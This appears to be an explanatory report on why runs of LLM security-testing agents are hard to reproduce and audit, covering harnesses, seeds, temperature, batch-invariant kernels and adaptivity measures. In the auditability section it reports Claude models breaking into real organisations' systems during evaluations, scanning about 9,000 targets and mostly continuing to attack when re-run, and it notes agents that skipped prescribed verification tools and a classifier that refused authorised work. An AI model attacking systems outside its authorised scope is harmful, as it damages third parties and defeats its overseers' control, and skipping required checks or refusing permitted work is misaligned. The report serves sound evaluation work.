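# Reproducibility and auditability of adaptive LLM agents in security testing

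## Security-testing agents, and what it means to reproduce or audit a run

A security-testing agent is a large language model (LLM) running in a loop. It issues commands to a computer system, reads the output and decides what to do next, to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Security firms use such agents to test their clients' systems, and AI developers use them to measure how well a new model can attack. Because the model chooses each step based on the last result, two runs against an unchanged target can take different routes and end in different reports. This makes results hard to repeat and, without good records, hard to check.

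### Penetration tests, exercises and scope

Penetration testing is older than the LLM agents that now do it. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes evaluators who mimic real attacks to get around a system's security features, often on real systems and data and with the tools that real attackers use. Most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into reconnaissance (gathering information), enumeration (identifying services and entry points), exploitation (getting in) and post-exploitation (gaining higher privileges and moving to further machines). Testers search broadly at first, then follow promising paths in depth, and they must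 keep deciding when to give up on a path.

Permission separates a penetration test from a crime. A test's scope is the set of systems and actions that the target's owner has authorised. The parties normally agree on the scope in advance in a rules of engagement document, which, according to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry, gives the team authority to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Security* that even an unauthorised port scan is grounds for legal action in many jurisdictions. They add that scanning infrastructure that a customer only partly owns can count as unauthorised access even when that customer ordered the test.

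A capture-the-flag exercise is an artificial version of the same job. The organiser hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on a machine, and the participant has to break in and retrieve it. Deng and colleagues note that the designers of these exercises build in a path to the flag, whereas a real system may have no exploitable weakness. Capturing the flag also proves that the participant succeeded. A client's report consists of findings, each a claim that the target has a particular weakness, and dos Santos (2026) observes in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* that such a report contains no such proof. Comparing two runs of an exercise can therefore be as simple as checking whether both captured the flag, while comparing two penetration tests means going through the findings one by one.

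Most published measurements come from exercises and laboratory networks. An exception is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

### How an agent does the work

The model cannot access a network by itself. Ordinary software called the harness sends it prompts, executes the commands it writes, enforces limits and keeps the logs. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a small harness for research, written in 630 lines of Python. Its planner keeps a list of tasks and hands one at a time to an executor, which issues commands over a remote login to a Linux machine inside the target network, reads the output and corrects commands that fail. The executor then returns a summary, and the harness discards the executor.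 The next executor starts with a fresh memory, but any changes the previous one made to the target remain.

Suppose the authorised target is a single laboratory machine. The harness gives the model the goal, the machine's address and a list of tools. The model writes a command for Nmap, a program that checks which network ports on a machine accept connections and tries to identify the service behind each. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which lists a file-transfer service on one port, a web server on another and Windows file sharing on a third. The model then proposes an anonymous login to the file-transfer service. It will probably list the files next if the login works, and may turn to the web server if it fails. On another run, it might have started with the web server, found a password there and never tried the file-transfer service.

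Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the same loop as

S → Y → A → O → S′

where S is the agent's state (goal, history, memory, tools and surroundings), Y the text the model produces, A the action the harness extracts from that text, O the observation that comes back, and S′ the updated state from which the next round begins. One attempt at a test, from first prompt to stop, is a run, and the full ordered sequence of outputs, commands and observations in it is the run's trajectory. Early observations can weigh heavily on everything after them. In *AutoPenBench* (2024), an early benchmark, agents reliably managed network discovery but then leaned on the service descriptions from Nmap instead of probing the target further.

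A scanner script, by contrast, might run Nmap, then a program that maps the website, then a vulnerability scanner, in that order every time. Noumi and colleagues call this a constant plan. On their account, it remains a script even if it includes a sophisticated language model, because a model that only writes up the results doesn't control what happens next. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) similarly distinguishes deterministic, rule-based tools such as Nessus from agents that combine a deterministic harness with a non-deterministic model. This contrast is slightly too simple, because commercial scanners do branch, for instance by running web checks only where a web server answers. But they branch by written rules, so the same responses lead to the same next step. Noumi and colleagues argue that the more an agent's plan depends on what it observes, the less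 reproducible it becomes, a claim that needs separate examination.

### Tokens, temperature and seeds

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability across candidate tokens. In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, four candidates have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The highest-scoring token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. A temperature of zero usually means always choosing the highest-scoring token. Otherwise, the software gives each token a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, draws a number in that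 interval, and picks the token whose share contains it. At temperature 1, for example, a draw of 0.70 selects the second candidate. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, and its starting number, the seed, determines their whole sequence. In principle, a sampled run can therefore be repeated token for token with the same model, context, software, numerical conditions and seed. Hosted services seldom guarantee all of these conditions, and their output can vary even at temperature zero. Deng and colleagues set the temperature to zero but still reported the best of three trials because, they said, penetration testing is "inherently non-deterministic".

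### Where variation enters

Token sampling is only one source of divergence between runs. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources by layer, and their scheme applies to security testing with little change. The examples in the third column are illustrations.

| Layer | What differs | Example in a security test | What can hold it still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The token drawn | The agent tries the web server before the file share | Same model, context and decoding settings, with the same random draws |
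| Model serving | The probabilities themselves | Other users' requests share the server, and two nearly tied commands change places | Self-hosting with control of versions and batching; usually not a seed |
| Context construction | The text the model receives | A summary of an earlier scan leaves out an open port | Saving and reusing the exact context, memory and tool list |
| Parsing and retries | The action the harness extracts | A badly formed command triggers a retry, or a time limit cuts a scan short | Fixed parser, validation rules and timing |
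| Tools and target | The observation returned | A service has crashed since the last run | Snapshots, simulated services or recorded responses |

A seed affects only the top row, so fixing it is weak evidence that a run is reproducible. Differences in one row also lead to differences in others. One changed token can change a command, which changes the observation and therefore the context for every later choice.

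The bottom row is especially hard to control in security work because the test itself disturbs the target. Happe and Cito list the usual side effects: an exploit can crash the machine, enumeration can trigger intrusion detection, and password guessing can lock accounts. Unless the tester restores the target between runs, the second run faces a different target from the first. Serving can also change without any action by the tester. Noumi and colleagues describe a component of their system that began refusing authorised work it had done a week earlier; their code was the same, but the model provider had altered its safety classifier. Context matters too, because an agent that has lost the results of its first scan is working on a different problem from one that still has them. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) notes that loss of session context was the most frequent cause of failed trials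 in the original evaluation of PentestGPT, an influential early system.

### Four meanings of "reproducible"

Two customers of Noumi and colleagues independently complained that repeated scans gave different numbers of findings, although neither the target code nor the model version had changed. Whether that is a defect depends on what the supplier promised, and a promise of "reproducible" scans can mean at least four things.

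In the strictest sense, reproducing a run means that a re-run, a fresh execution under the same stated conditions with the model choosing again, follows the same trajectory. "The same trajectory" also needs defining. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the order in which an agent calls its tools, the arguments it passes to them and its final text, and holds that the order repeats much more consistently than the arguments. This is a problem for security testing because the arguments contain the target's address. Two runs that both call Nmap and then a web crawler match by tool order, even if one scanned a machine outside the scope.

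A client is more likely to want the same set of findings. Noumi and colleagues measure this as the number of findings common to both runs divided by the number that appear in either. If one run reports weaknesses A, B, C and D and another reports B, C, D and E, the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Counts alone, which were what the customers had noticed, would show no difference here because both reports contain four findings. Two runs can agree well on findings even when their trajectories have almost nothing in common, particularly if the harness removes duplicates and assigns severity from a fixed table. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), on agents that review transactions, warns that different sequences of calls can lead to the same decision, and that the difference may be harmless or may mean that the agent consulted different information. In security testing, two runs could both produce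 clean reports even though one tested the login page and the other never reached it.

Researchers often use "reproducible" in a looser sense, to mean that the distribution of results over many runs is stable. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents that study electrical power systems, explicitly adopts this sense. Its task and scoring should be deterministic, but the agent only has to produce statistically stable measurements over repeated independent runs. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, used 400 runs to study agents in this way. This is the natural standard for comparing models, and a single run is a poor guide to the distribution. In Happe and Cito's five runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the agent compromised a mean of 37.75 accounts an hour, with a deviation of 20.13. However, a client who paid for one test can learn little from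 a stable average about what that test missed.

In exact replay, the harness re-executes a recorded run and feeds back the logged model outputs and tool results, so the model makes no new choices and the replay guarantees nothing about future runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) states that this requires recording every non-deterministic input, including the model's own output. Even then, whether a replay succeeds depends on what the checker compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs passed a comparison of printed output, database changes and test verdicts. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 passed. Most of this 26-run difference was in the printed output. Comparing only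 database changes and verdicts reduced the difference to four runs, with one case undetermined.

Terminology in this area is inconsistent enough to mislead readers. *Replayable Financial Agents* uses "replay" to mean a repeated execution under a stated configuration, which this report calls a re-run. The replay tool that comes with Cochise displays a captured run without executing any of its commands. Anyone judging a test has to find out which of these the tester did.

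### Auditability

A run is auditable if someone other than the tester can establish afterwards what the agent did, to which systems, on whose authority and with what result. Dos Santos lists these four things as what an operator must be able to state after a test. A log of commands and outputs covers the actions and the systems they reached. Establishing the result requires raw evidence, such as the web server's response, because the agent's description of it may be wrong. Evidence of authority has to come from outside the trajectory, from the rules of engagement or a signed grant. Cochise, for example, logs every prompt, model output, command and command output, and keeps the file on a separate machine where the agent cannot alter it. That is a good research record, but dos Santos found no enforced authorisation in the version examined, and an auditor cannot tell from a complete list of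 commands which ones the client had allowed.

A run can be auditable without being repeatable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic searched the stored transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The transcripts were still detailed enough to show, for instance, that an internal research model had scanned roughly 9,000 targets, entered one company's application with the help of an exposed debug page, and stopped after concluding that its target was real. The prompts had not specified which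 systems the models were authorised to test.

In work published in September, Anthropic restarted that model from points in the recorded run. The model went on attacking in most of the new continuations, and Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. In the longer continuations, a model simulated the tools' responses, and Anthropic acknowledges that the simulation could not perfectly reproduce the original environment, so these were not full re-runs. A tester who had discarded the transcript and relied on repetition would probably have reported that the model does not stop. The transcripts were weaker evidence of motive. In July Anthropic had accepted the models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but in September it withdrew that reading as too strong.

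In the reverse case, a tester runs a small model on a local machine, with a fixed seed, against a fresh snapshot of a virtual machine, and keeps only the final list of findings. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly, so anyone with the same set-up will get the same list if the tools and the target also behave identically. But the list contains no commands, addresses or record of authorisation. A colleague could recover the commands by running the test again with logging on, as long as the model and the snapshot survive. The new log would be direct evidence only about the new run, and it would not show who had authorised the old one.

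## Whether adaptivity itself makes runs harder to reproduce

An agent is adaptive to the degree that its next action depends on what it has observed. If adaptivity itself made runs unrepeatable, testers would have to choose between an agent that responds to its target and a test that a colleague can repeat. Noumi and colleagues argue that roughly this trade-off exists, using a measure of how much a system's plan depends on its observations and a bound on how often two runs can match.

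### The case against adaptive agents

The measure, α, relies on two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair choice between two plans has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair choice among eight has 3 bits, and a plan that never changes has none. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If P is the sequence of commands that the system executed and O the sequence of observations it received, then

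α = I(P;O) / H(P)

α is the share of the uncertainty about the plan that the observations explain, and it runs from 0 to 1. Noumi and colleagues assign 0 to any plan that never varies, such as that of a fixed scanner script, and 1 to a plan that follows entirely from what the system has seen. They propose to estimate α from logs by comparing how much the plan varies over repeated runs on one target with how much it varies across different targets. They write that every increase in α is also an increase in non-reproducibility.

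Their bound comes from a separate argument. Whenever the model samples a decision, two independent runs may choose differently. Let L be the number of sampled decisions in a run, and κ (kappa) the largest probability that any one of them comes out the same way twice. Two runs follow the same trajectory only if they agree on all L decisions, so

Pr(two runs agree on every decision) ≤ κ^L

With κ = 0.99, the ceiling is about 0.61 for a run of 50 decisions and about 0.05 for a run of 300, so two long runs will almost certainly diverge. The true figures may be lower, because κ is the repeatability of the most repeatable decision and other decisions may be less repeatable.

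Two conclusions that Noumi and colleagues draw from the bound need correcting. The first is that the number of decisions, L, matters "exponentially more" than how predictable each one is, κ. When κ is close to 1, κ^L is roughly exp(−L(1−κ)), so a tenfold cut in L has the same effect as a tenfold cut in 1−κ. With 300 decisions and κ = 0.99, either cutting the decisions to 30 or raising κ to 0.999 raises the ceiling to 0.74. The second is that a lower temperature reduces κ, when it normally raises it. In the four-token example from Hydari and Iqbal, two independent draws pick the same token about 47% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 76% of the time at 0.5. Noumi and colleagues' practical advice, to take decisions away from the model where possible, doesn't depend on either conclusion.

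*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, makes the same point without the mathematics. It says autonomous agents complicate reproducibility because the person who sets one up specifies its tools, resources and prompts but not the steps it will take with them.

### An adaptive agent that repeats exactly

The claim about α does not follow from the definition of α. This conclusion is an inference, not an experimental result, though some of the steps come from published work.

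An agent with no uncontrolled randomness will repeat its run exactly against a frozen target, meaning one that starts in the same state each time and always answers the same commands in the same way. Hydari and Iqbal prove the part of this that concerns the model. They imagine two copies with the same weights, context, decoding code and random-number generator state, running on hardware that computes the same scores from the same input. The copies compute identical probabilities and make identical draws, so they produce the same token. Each copy appends that token to its context, so the contexts remain equal and, by induction, all later tokens match too. Their tutorial includes a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model, and stops if they produce different tokens.

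The whole agent is then repeatable too, because identical tokens give an identical command, the frozen target returns identical output, and the next round begins from the same state. The agent can revise its plan after every scan and still produce the same run each time, just as a chess program with no randomness gives the same replies to the same moves.

*ASIA* (2026), which describes an agent that searches for mathematical models of dynamic systems, also attributes the differences between searches to the randomness of the language model's output. Its remedy is to run an open-weight model locally and fix the weights, prompts, decoding settings and seeds, which leaves the agent as adaptive as before.

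The bound also supports this view, because it contains no α. An agent that samples nothing has L = 0, so its ceiling is κ⁰ = 1 however adaptive it is. Conversely, a model could sample 300 commands before seeing any output. Its adaptivity would be zero, yet with κ = 0.99 it would have the same 5% ceiling as an agent that made 300 sampled decisions in response to the target. The bound assumes that the two runs sample independently, which is not true of runs that share a seed under the matched conditions that Hydari and Iqbal describe.

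### What α measures

Total uncertainty about the plan splits into a part that the observations explain and a part that they leave over:

H(P) = I(P;O) + H(P|O)

The last term, H(P|O), is the uncertainty about the plan that remains for someone who knows all the observations. By the definition of α, it equals (1−α)H(P). If the plan has 10 bits of uncertainty, an α of 0.3 leaves 7 bits unexplained and an α of 0.8 leaves 2. For a given H(P), a higher α therefore means less unexplained randomness, which is the opposite of what the claim requires.

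One defence of the claim is that H(P) doesn't stay fixed. A team that gives its agent more tools and more freedom might raise H(P) from 10 bits to 50 while α rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and the unexplained part would then grow from 7 bits to 10. Noumi and colleagues also define their systems as built from stochastic policies, so each new decision that depends on an observation is also sampled. Their claim therefore fairly describes what tends to happen when a team replaces a script with an agent. But the loss of repeatability comes from the added sampling, and a team that measured only α could not tell whether repeatability had fallen.

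Another problem is that α does not reflect the order of events. Suppose an agent picks one of two commands by flipping a coin, and the output shows which command it ran. The plan has 1 bit of uncertainty and the output removes all of it, so α = 1, the highest possible score. But the agent chose the command before any output arrived, so no observation guided the choice.

Directed information avoids this. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use a generalised form of it to define an agent's plasticity, the influence of its observations on its actions. In its basic form, for actions A₁ to Aₙ and observations O₁ to Oₙ, the flow from observations to actions is

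Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

At each step, the formula measures only the information that earlier observations add to a prediction of the next action, beyond what earlier actions provide. A similar formula measures the flow from actions to observations, and the two flows add up to the total mutual information. In the coin-flip case, the entire bit flows from the command to the output. Abel and colleagues also prove that a deterministic agent can have positive plasticity and that an agent that ignores its observations always has zero plasticity, so adaptivity and randomness are separate properties.

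An invented example shows how the measures compare. A tester picks at random between two frozen laboratory machines, one offering only file transfer and the other only a web server. Every agent scans the chosen machine and then issues one more command, which can be identified from its output.

| Agent's second command | H(P) across both machines | α | Share of H(P) due to earlier observations | Chance that two runs on the same machine match |
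|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the web server (a script) | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| A coin flip that ignores the scan | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Always the service that the scan found | 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The service that the scan found, nine times in ten | 1 bit | 1 | 0.53 | 82% |

Three of the four agents score α = 1, but their chances of repeating a run range from 50% to 100%. The share due to earlier observations distinguishes them, and among the agents with 1 bit of uncertainty, the more adaptive ones are more repeatable. The script is also perfectly repeatable, so the relationship holds only between agents whose plans vary equally across targets.

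Noumi and colleagues' log-based estimate is better than their formula. For the agent that follows the scan nine times in ten, the plan varies by 1 bit across the two machines and by 0.47 bits on either machine alone, and the difference is the 0.53 in the table. With frozen targets, the estimate and the formula always agree, because all variation on a single machine comes from the agent's own sampling. A high value of the estimate is a good sign for repeatability.

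Measuring adaptivity by plasticity requires more than one target, however. Abel and colleagues show that every agent's plasticity is zero in a deterministic environment, because the commands fully determine the output and the output adds no information. With a single deterministic target, this measure can't distinguish an agent that considers every line of output from a script that issues the same commands. It detects adaptivity only across targets that could have responded differently, whereas a client who asks for a repeatable test has one target in mind.

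### How adaptivity enlarges small differences

The objection to adaptivity that still holds is that it can make runs differ more. An adaptive agent carries a small difference into later steps and often enlarges it.

If each command in a ten-command script has a 10% chance of coming out differently on a second run, perhaps because a model fills in one of the arguments, the chance that all ten match is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average one command differs, and a change in one command doesn't affect the others. If an agent has the same 10% chance of departing from the first run at each step, but any departure changes every later command, the chance of a complete match is still about 35%, yet on average about four of the ten commands differ. The κ^L bound is the same for both systems because it limits only how often whole runs match and doesn't measure how much they differ.

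The first difference between two runs may look unimportant. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that, in one run, selects customers whose status is "active" and, in another, those whose status is "active" or "pending". This small change in wording materially changes the query. In a security test, one changed digit in a port number could determine whether the agent finds the vulnerable service.

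*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cascade in security agents, where early differences between runs compound until the same agent can reach markedly different conclusions on the same task. It is a position paper with no measurements of its own, but it identifies a cause of divergence specific to agents that write code. In its hypothetical example, an agent writes a test program to feed malformed input to a target. The test program crashes because of a memory error in its own code, and the agent reports a flaw in the target. Another run that wrote the test program correctly would report nothing, although the target was the same.

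In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed the first two years of work on LLM security agents and concluded that the agents could break into systems but were unreliable, because the same prototype found different vulnerabilities in the same testbed on different runs. Minimal changes to a prompt, or a switch of model version, could also alter trajectories substantially. These observations come from models that newer ones surpassed long ago, and they don't separate the effect of adaptivity from that of sampling, because the agents had both.

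*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested, outside security, whether an agent's runs become more repeatable when it is allowed only one tool at each stage. It measured how many of 100 runs followed the most common trace exactly, using two fairly small models on two office tasks. Of the four combinations of model and task, the share of matching runs rose from 42% to 55% in one, fell from 79% to 68% and from 56% to 38% in two others, and did not change significantly in the fourth. The choice of tools had hardly varied even without the restriction. The runs differed in the wording of the plan that the model wrote before starting, and when the harness required that plan in a fixed format, at least 98% of runs matched in every combination. If adaptive tool choice had been the source of the variation, removing it should have raised the share in every combination.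 However, both tasks were four-stage procedures with a known order, which gave the agent little to adapt to, so the result is weak evidence about penetration testing.

Adaptivity can also help runs reach the same findings. A script with a malformed command misses whatever that command would have found, while an agent that reads the error message can correct the command. Two runs that begin with different services may both find the same reused password. Their trajectories differ but their findings agree, whereas a less adaptive system might have produced matching trajectories and different findings. Measuring how often this happens requires repeated runs.

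### The price of a frozen target

An adaptive agent's run repeats exactly only if the target also behaves the same way, and keeping a target unchanged is difficult. In their AppWorld replays, Liu and Lu found four discrepancies in stored state even though the printed output and the test verdicts matched. A replay reuses the logged choices and may never read the altered data, but an agent making new choices might read it later and act differently.

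Freezing also makes tests less realistic. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that security benchmarks age as fast as people disclose and patch vulnerabilities, and that newer models may have read the published solutions during training. They note that researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although these were obsolete within two years. The radical alternative is to test agents on live systems, as bug bounty programmes already do with human testers. But live systems change from day to day, so two agents tested a month apart face different targets, and a mistake can damage a service that people rely on. As a compromise, the paper proposes keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and adding a changing set drawn from recent vulnerability disclosures and current competitions.

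Happe and Cito describe the same conflict from the practitioner's side. Benchmark designers want self-contained, reproducible test cases, but real assignments are often messy and cannot be repeated. Once a test has disturbed its target, the tester's knowledge of the network may be out of date. Rule-based tools need explicit instructions to discard outdated information. Happe and Cito think language models can often disregard it unprompted, and they give this as one reason for the models' success in security testing. If they are right, a benchmark that removes all disturbance to make runs repeatable also removes one of the conditions in which an adaptive agent is most useful.

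### The argument for leaving randomness in

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption made so far that variation between runs is a defect. They criticize deterministic inference, which means serving a model so that the same input and settings always give the same output. They argue that a language model represents a probability distribution over answers, so an evaluator who forces it to give one fixed answer learns little about the rest of that distribution. Rare but dangerous outputs may never appear in that single answer, so a model can look safer than it is.

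One experiment used four standard language-understanding tests and 17 models, with GPT-4o among the most recent. Each model answered the original questions and several reworded versions, once by always taking the most likely token and once by majority vote over ten sampled answers. Accuracy fell less on the reworded questions with voting. The Claude model in the set kept 85–91% of its original accuracy with voting and 79–82% without it.

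The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sampled side had ten attempts and the deterministic side had one, so part of the gain may come from the voting. The deterministic side also took the most likely token every time, which is only one way to make a model repeatable. An evaluator could draw ten samples with ten recorded seeds on a deterministic server to get variety that is repeatable. The experiment is therefore more an argument against relying on a single answer than against repeatability. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression testing, and object only to making them the norm for deployment and evaluation.

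In security testing, there is a strong argument against restricting an agent to a single answer. Happe and Cito recount how the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's 2025 model o3 to look for flaws in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. Heelan ran the same prompt 100 times, and eight of the runs identified a previously unknown vulnerability. Fixing the seed of one of the other 92 runs would have produced a repeatable test that missed the flaw every time. At a success rate of 8%, ten independent runs would have had a 57% chance of finding it. Attackers can make as many attempts as their budgets allow, so defenders have reason to care about flaws the agent finds occasionally as well as those it finds reliably.

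Noumi and colleagues made a similar choice, despite their warnings about the drawbacks of autonomy. Their commercial platform, Inspectra, does not fix the temperature for each of its agents. They accept the resulting variation in exchange for broader exploration and try to recover stability elsewhere, for instance by sorting the target's files with fixed rules before any model processes them.

### The comparison with human testers

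Suppliers of agents can answer complaints about inconsistency by pointing out that people are inconsistent too. In an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, a writer who has compared several AI tools with human testers says that two testers working on the same application at the same time may find some of the same flaws but will often report completely different findings. The writer adds that older automated tools were deterministic and repeatable, though weak on web applications and business-logic flaws, but gives no figures for either point.

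Even if the observation is correct, it supports less than it seems to, because two human testers differ in training, habits and experience and so should be compared to two different models. A re-run uses the same model and the same instructions. The human equivalent would be one tester doing the same job twice with no memory of the first attempt, which nobody can arrange. Agents are easier to study than people in this respect, because a tester can clear an agent's memory and run it again as often as the budget allows.

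The reply that human testers also vary works best for a client who would otherwise have hired one. That client would have received one tester's judgement on one occasion, so an agent that varies no more than human testers do makes matters no worse. The reply works less well for a client who is replacing a scanner and runs the agent every week to check whether last week's repairs held. If a finding disappears from the new report, that client needs to know whether someone fixed the flaw or the agent took another route. The comparison also does not help a researcher who wants to know which of two models attacks better, because variation among human testers has no bearing on whether a difference between the models is real.

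### Which kind of reproducibility to promise

Adaptivity doesn't rule out repeatability, so a tester has to decide which of the four senses of repeatability to offer, as each suits different circumstances. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents carry an explicit commitment, which may be full (the same context and seed always give the same output), statistical (repeated outputs match to at least a stated degree) or none. Declaring the commitment in advance is sensible, but the threshold needs care. For agents that write prose, the paper sets the required character match at 0.10 and reports an average match of 0.114 between models from different providers. A supplier could therefore switch to another company's model and, on average, still meet the commitment.

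A laboratory can realistically promise that a re-run will follow the same trajectory if it controls the model, the server and a restorable copy of the target. A firm that uses a hosted model on a client's live network controls none of these and should not make that promise.

Agreement on findings is closer to what most clients want. Noumi and colleagues consider it attainable, given fixed rules for removing duplicates and assigning severity. A promise of such agreement has to include a number, such as the expected overlap between the findings of two runs, and it covers only the results, not the work behind them. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark modelled on banks' identity checks, agents reached 31–49% of their correct answers without running any of the prescribed verification tools.

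A stable distribution is the usual standard for comparing models and also suits anyone tracking one model over time, but establishing it takes many runs. Happe and Cito add that repetition may be impossible in a covert exercise, where each further attempt makes the defenders more likely to notice. Exact replay suits an auditor or a client in a dispute, but the supplier has to set up recording before the run begins.

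A firm can combine these promises. For example, if it tests a live network with a hosted model, it could offer a replayable record of that run and an overlap figure measured on a laboratory copy of a similar system, and state in the contract that a second run may take a different path.

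## Controlling the model's randomness: seeds, temperature and deterministic inference

To guarantee the same trajectory on a re-run, a laboratory has to control both the model's random draws and the probabilities it draws from. Fixing the seed makes the draws repeatable. The probabilities are harder to control because they shift slightly with server load and what the server has processed before. Temperature zero eliminates the draws, but these shifts can still change a command the agent issues.

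### What a seed fixes

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes the two usual ways of picking a token, both of which generate pseudo-random numbers from the seed and the token's position in the text. The first is the draw between 0 and 1 described earlier. In the second, the software generates a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. With either method, the same probabilities, seed and position always give the same token.

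The condition about probabilities matters most. In the earlier four-token example, at a temperature of 1, the first candidate's share ends at about 0.64. If a rounding difference moved that boundary by 0.001, about one draw in a thousand would fall in the gap and select a different token, but an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in one test. Rinberg and colleagues note that repeated runs with a fixed seed often produce different outputs.

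A server can also accept a seed and still sample differently when the same request is repeated. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the standard sampling function in PyTorch, the library most open-source model servers use, is not repeatable when the server processes several requests together. SGLang's developers replaced it in their server with a function that computes the random noise for sampling from each request's seed, so sampling is repeatable even above temperature zero.

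If the harness draws a new seed for each model call from one generator, a single extra retry changes the seed of every later call, which can prevent the run from being reproduced. If the harness instead computes each seed from the run number and the call number, and numbers retries separately, a call keeps its seed as long as its number stays the same. Seeds do not control the target's responses or the text that the harness sends to the model.

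### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of significant digits and round after each addition. In the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so the order of addition can change the result:

(10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁷ + (−10¹⁷ + 1) = 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ = 0

In the second line, the format cannot represent −10¹⁷ + 1, so the computer rounds it to −10¹⁷ and the 1 disappears. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a less extreme case. Adding eight numbers that cancel to exactly zero produced 102 different totals across 10,000 random orders. A language model computes each token's score from very long sums, often in formats with far fewer digits, so the order of addition affects the last digits of every score.

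Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, shows that the order mostly doesn't change because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, although this is a common explanation. Its test program repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets exactly the same result each time. The operations a model needs to generate text can all work without depending on which core finishes first.

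The order of additions changes because servers group waiting requests into batches to use the hardware efficiently, and the batch size varies with traffic. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide their sums differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four terms. When one request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each processor to take whole sums, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Other people's traffic can therefore change the rounding even when the tester sends the same request.

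A rounding difference is usually too small to matter unless two tokens are nearly tied. If the model gives one command a score of 5.00 and another 4.99, a difference of 0.02 can reverse their order, and at temperature zero the software always picks the higher-scoring one. The model then generates every later token from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests first one at a time and then in changing batches, with 512 tokens of output each. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

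### The Feynman experiment and batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model generate 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

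Two completions chosen at random would agree on the 103rd token about 98% of the time, but two complete texts would match in at most 8% of cases, because no text appeared more than 78 times. This follows the κ^L bound from the previous section, except that the differences come from rounding instead of sampling. An agent's single command is much shorter than 1,000 tokens and will often repeat, but a whole run is less likely to, because it contains many commands and the reasoning around them.

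The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for a given request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Three kinds of operation needed the change: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Attention was the hardest, because kernels normally divide a long context into however many pieces will keep the GPU busy. A context of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 in one batch and a different number in the next. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so the same context always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

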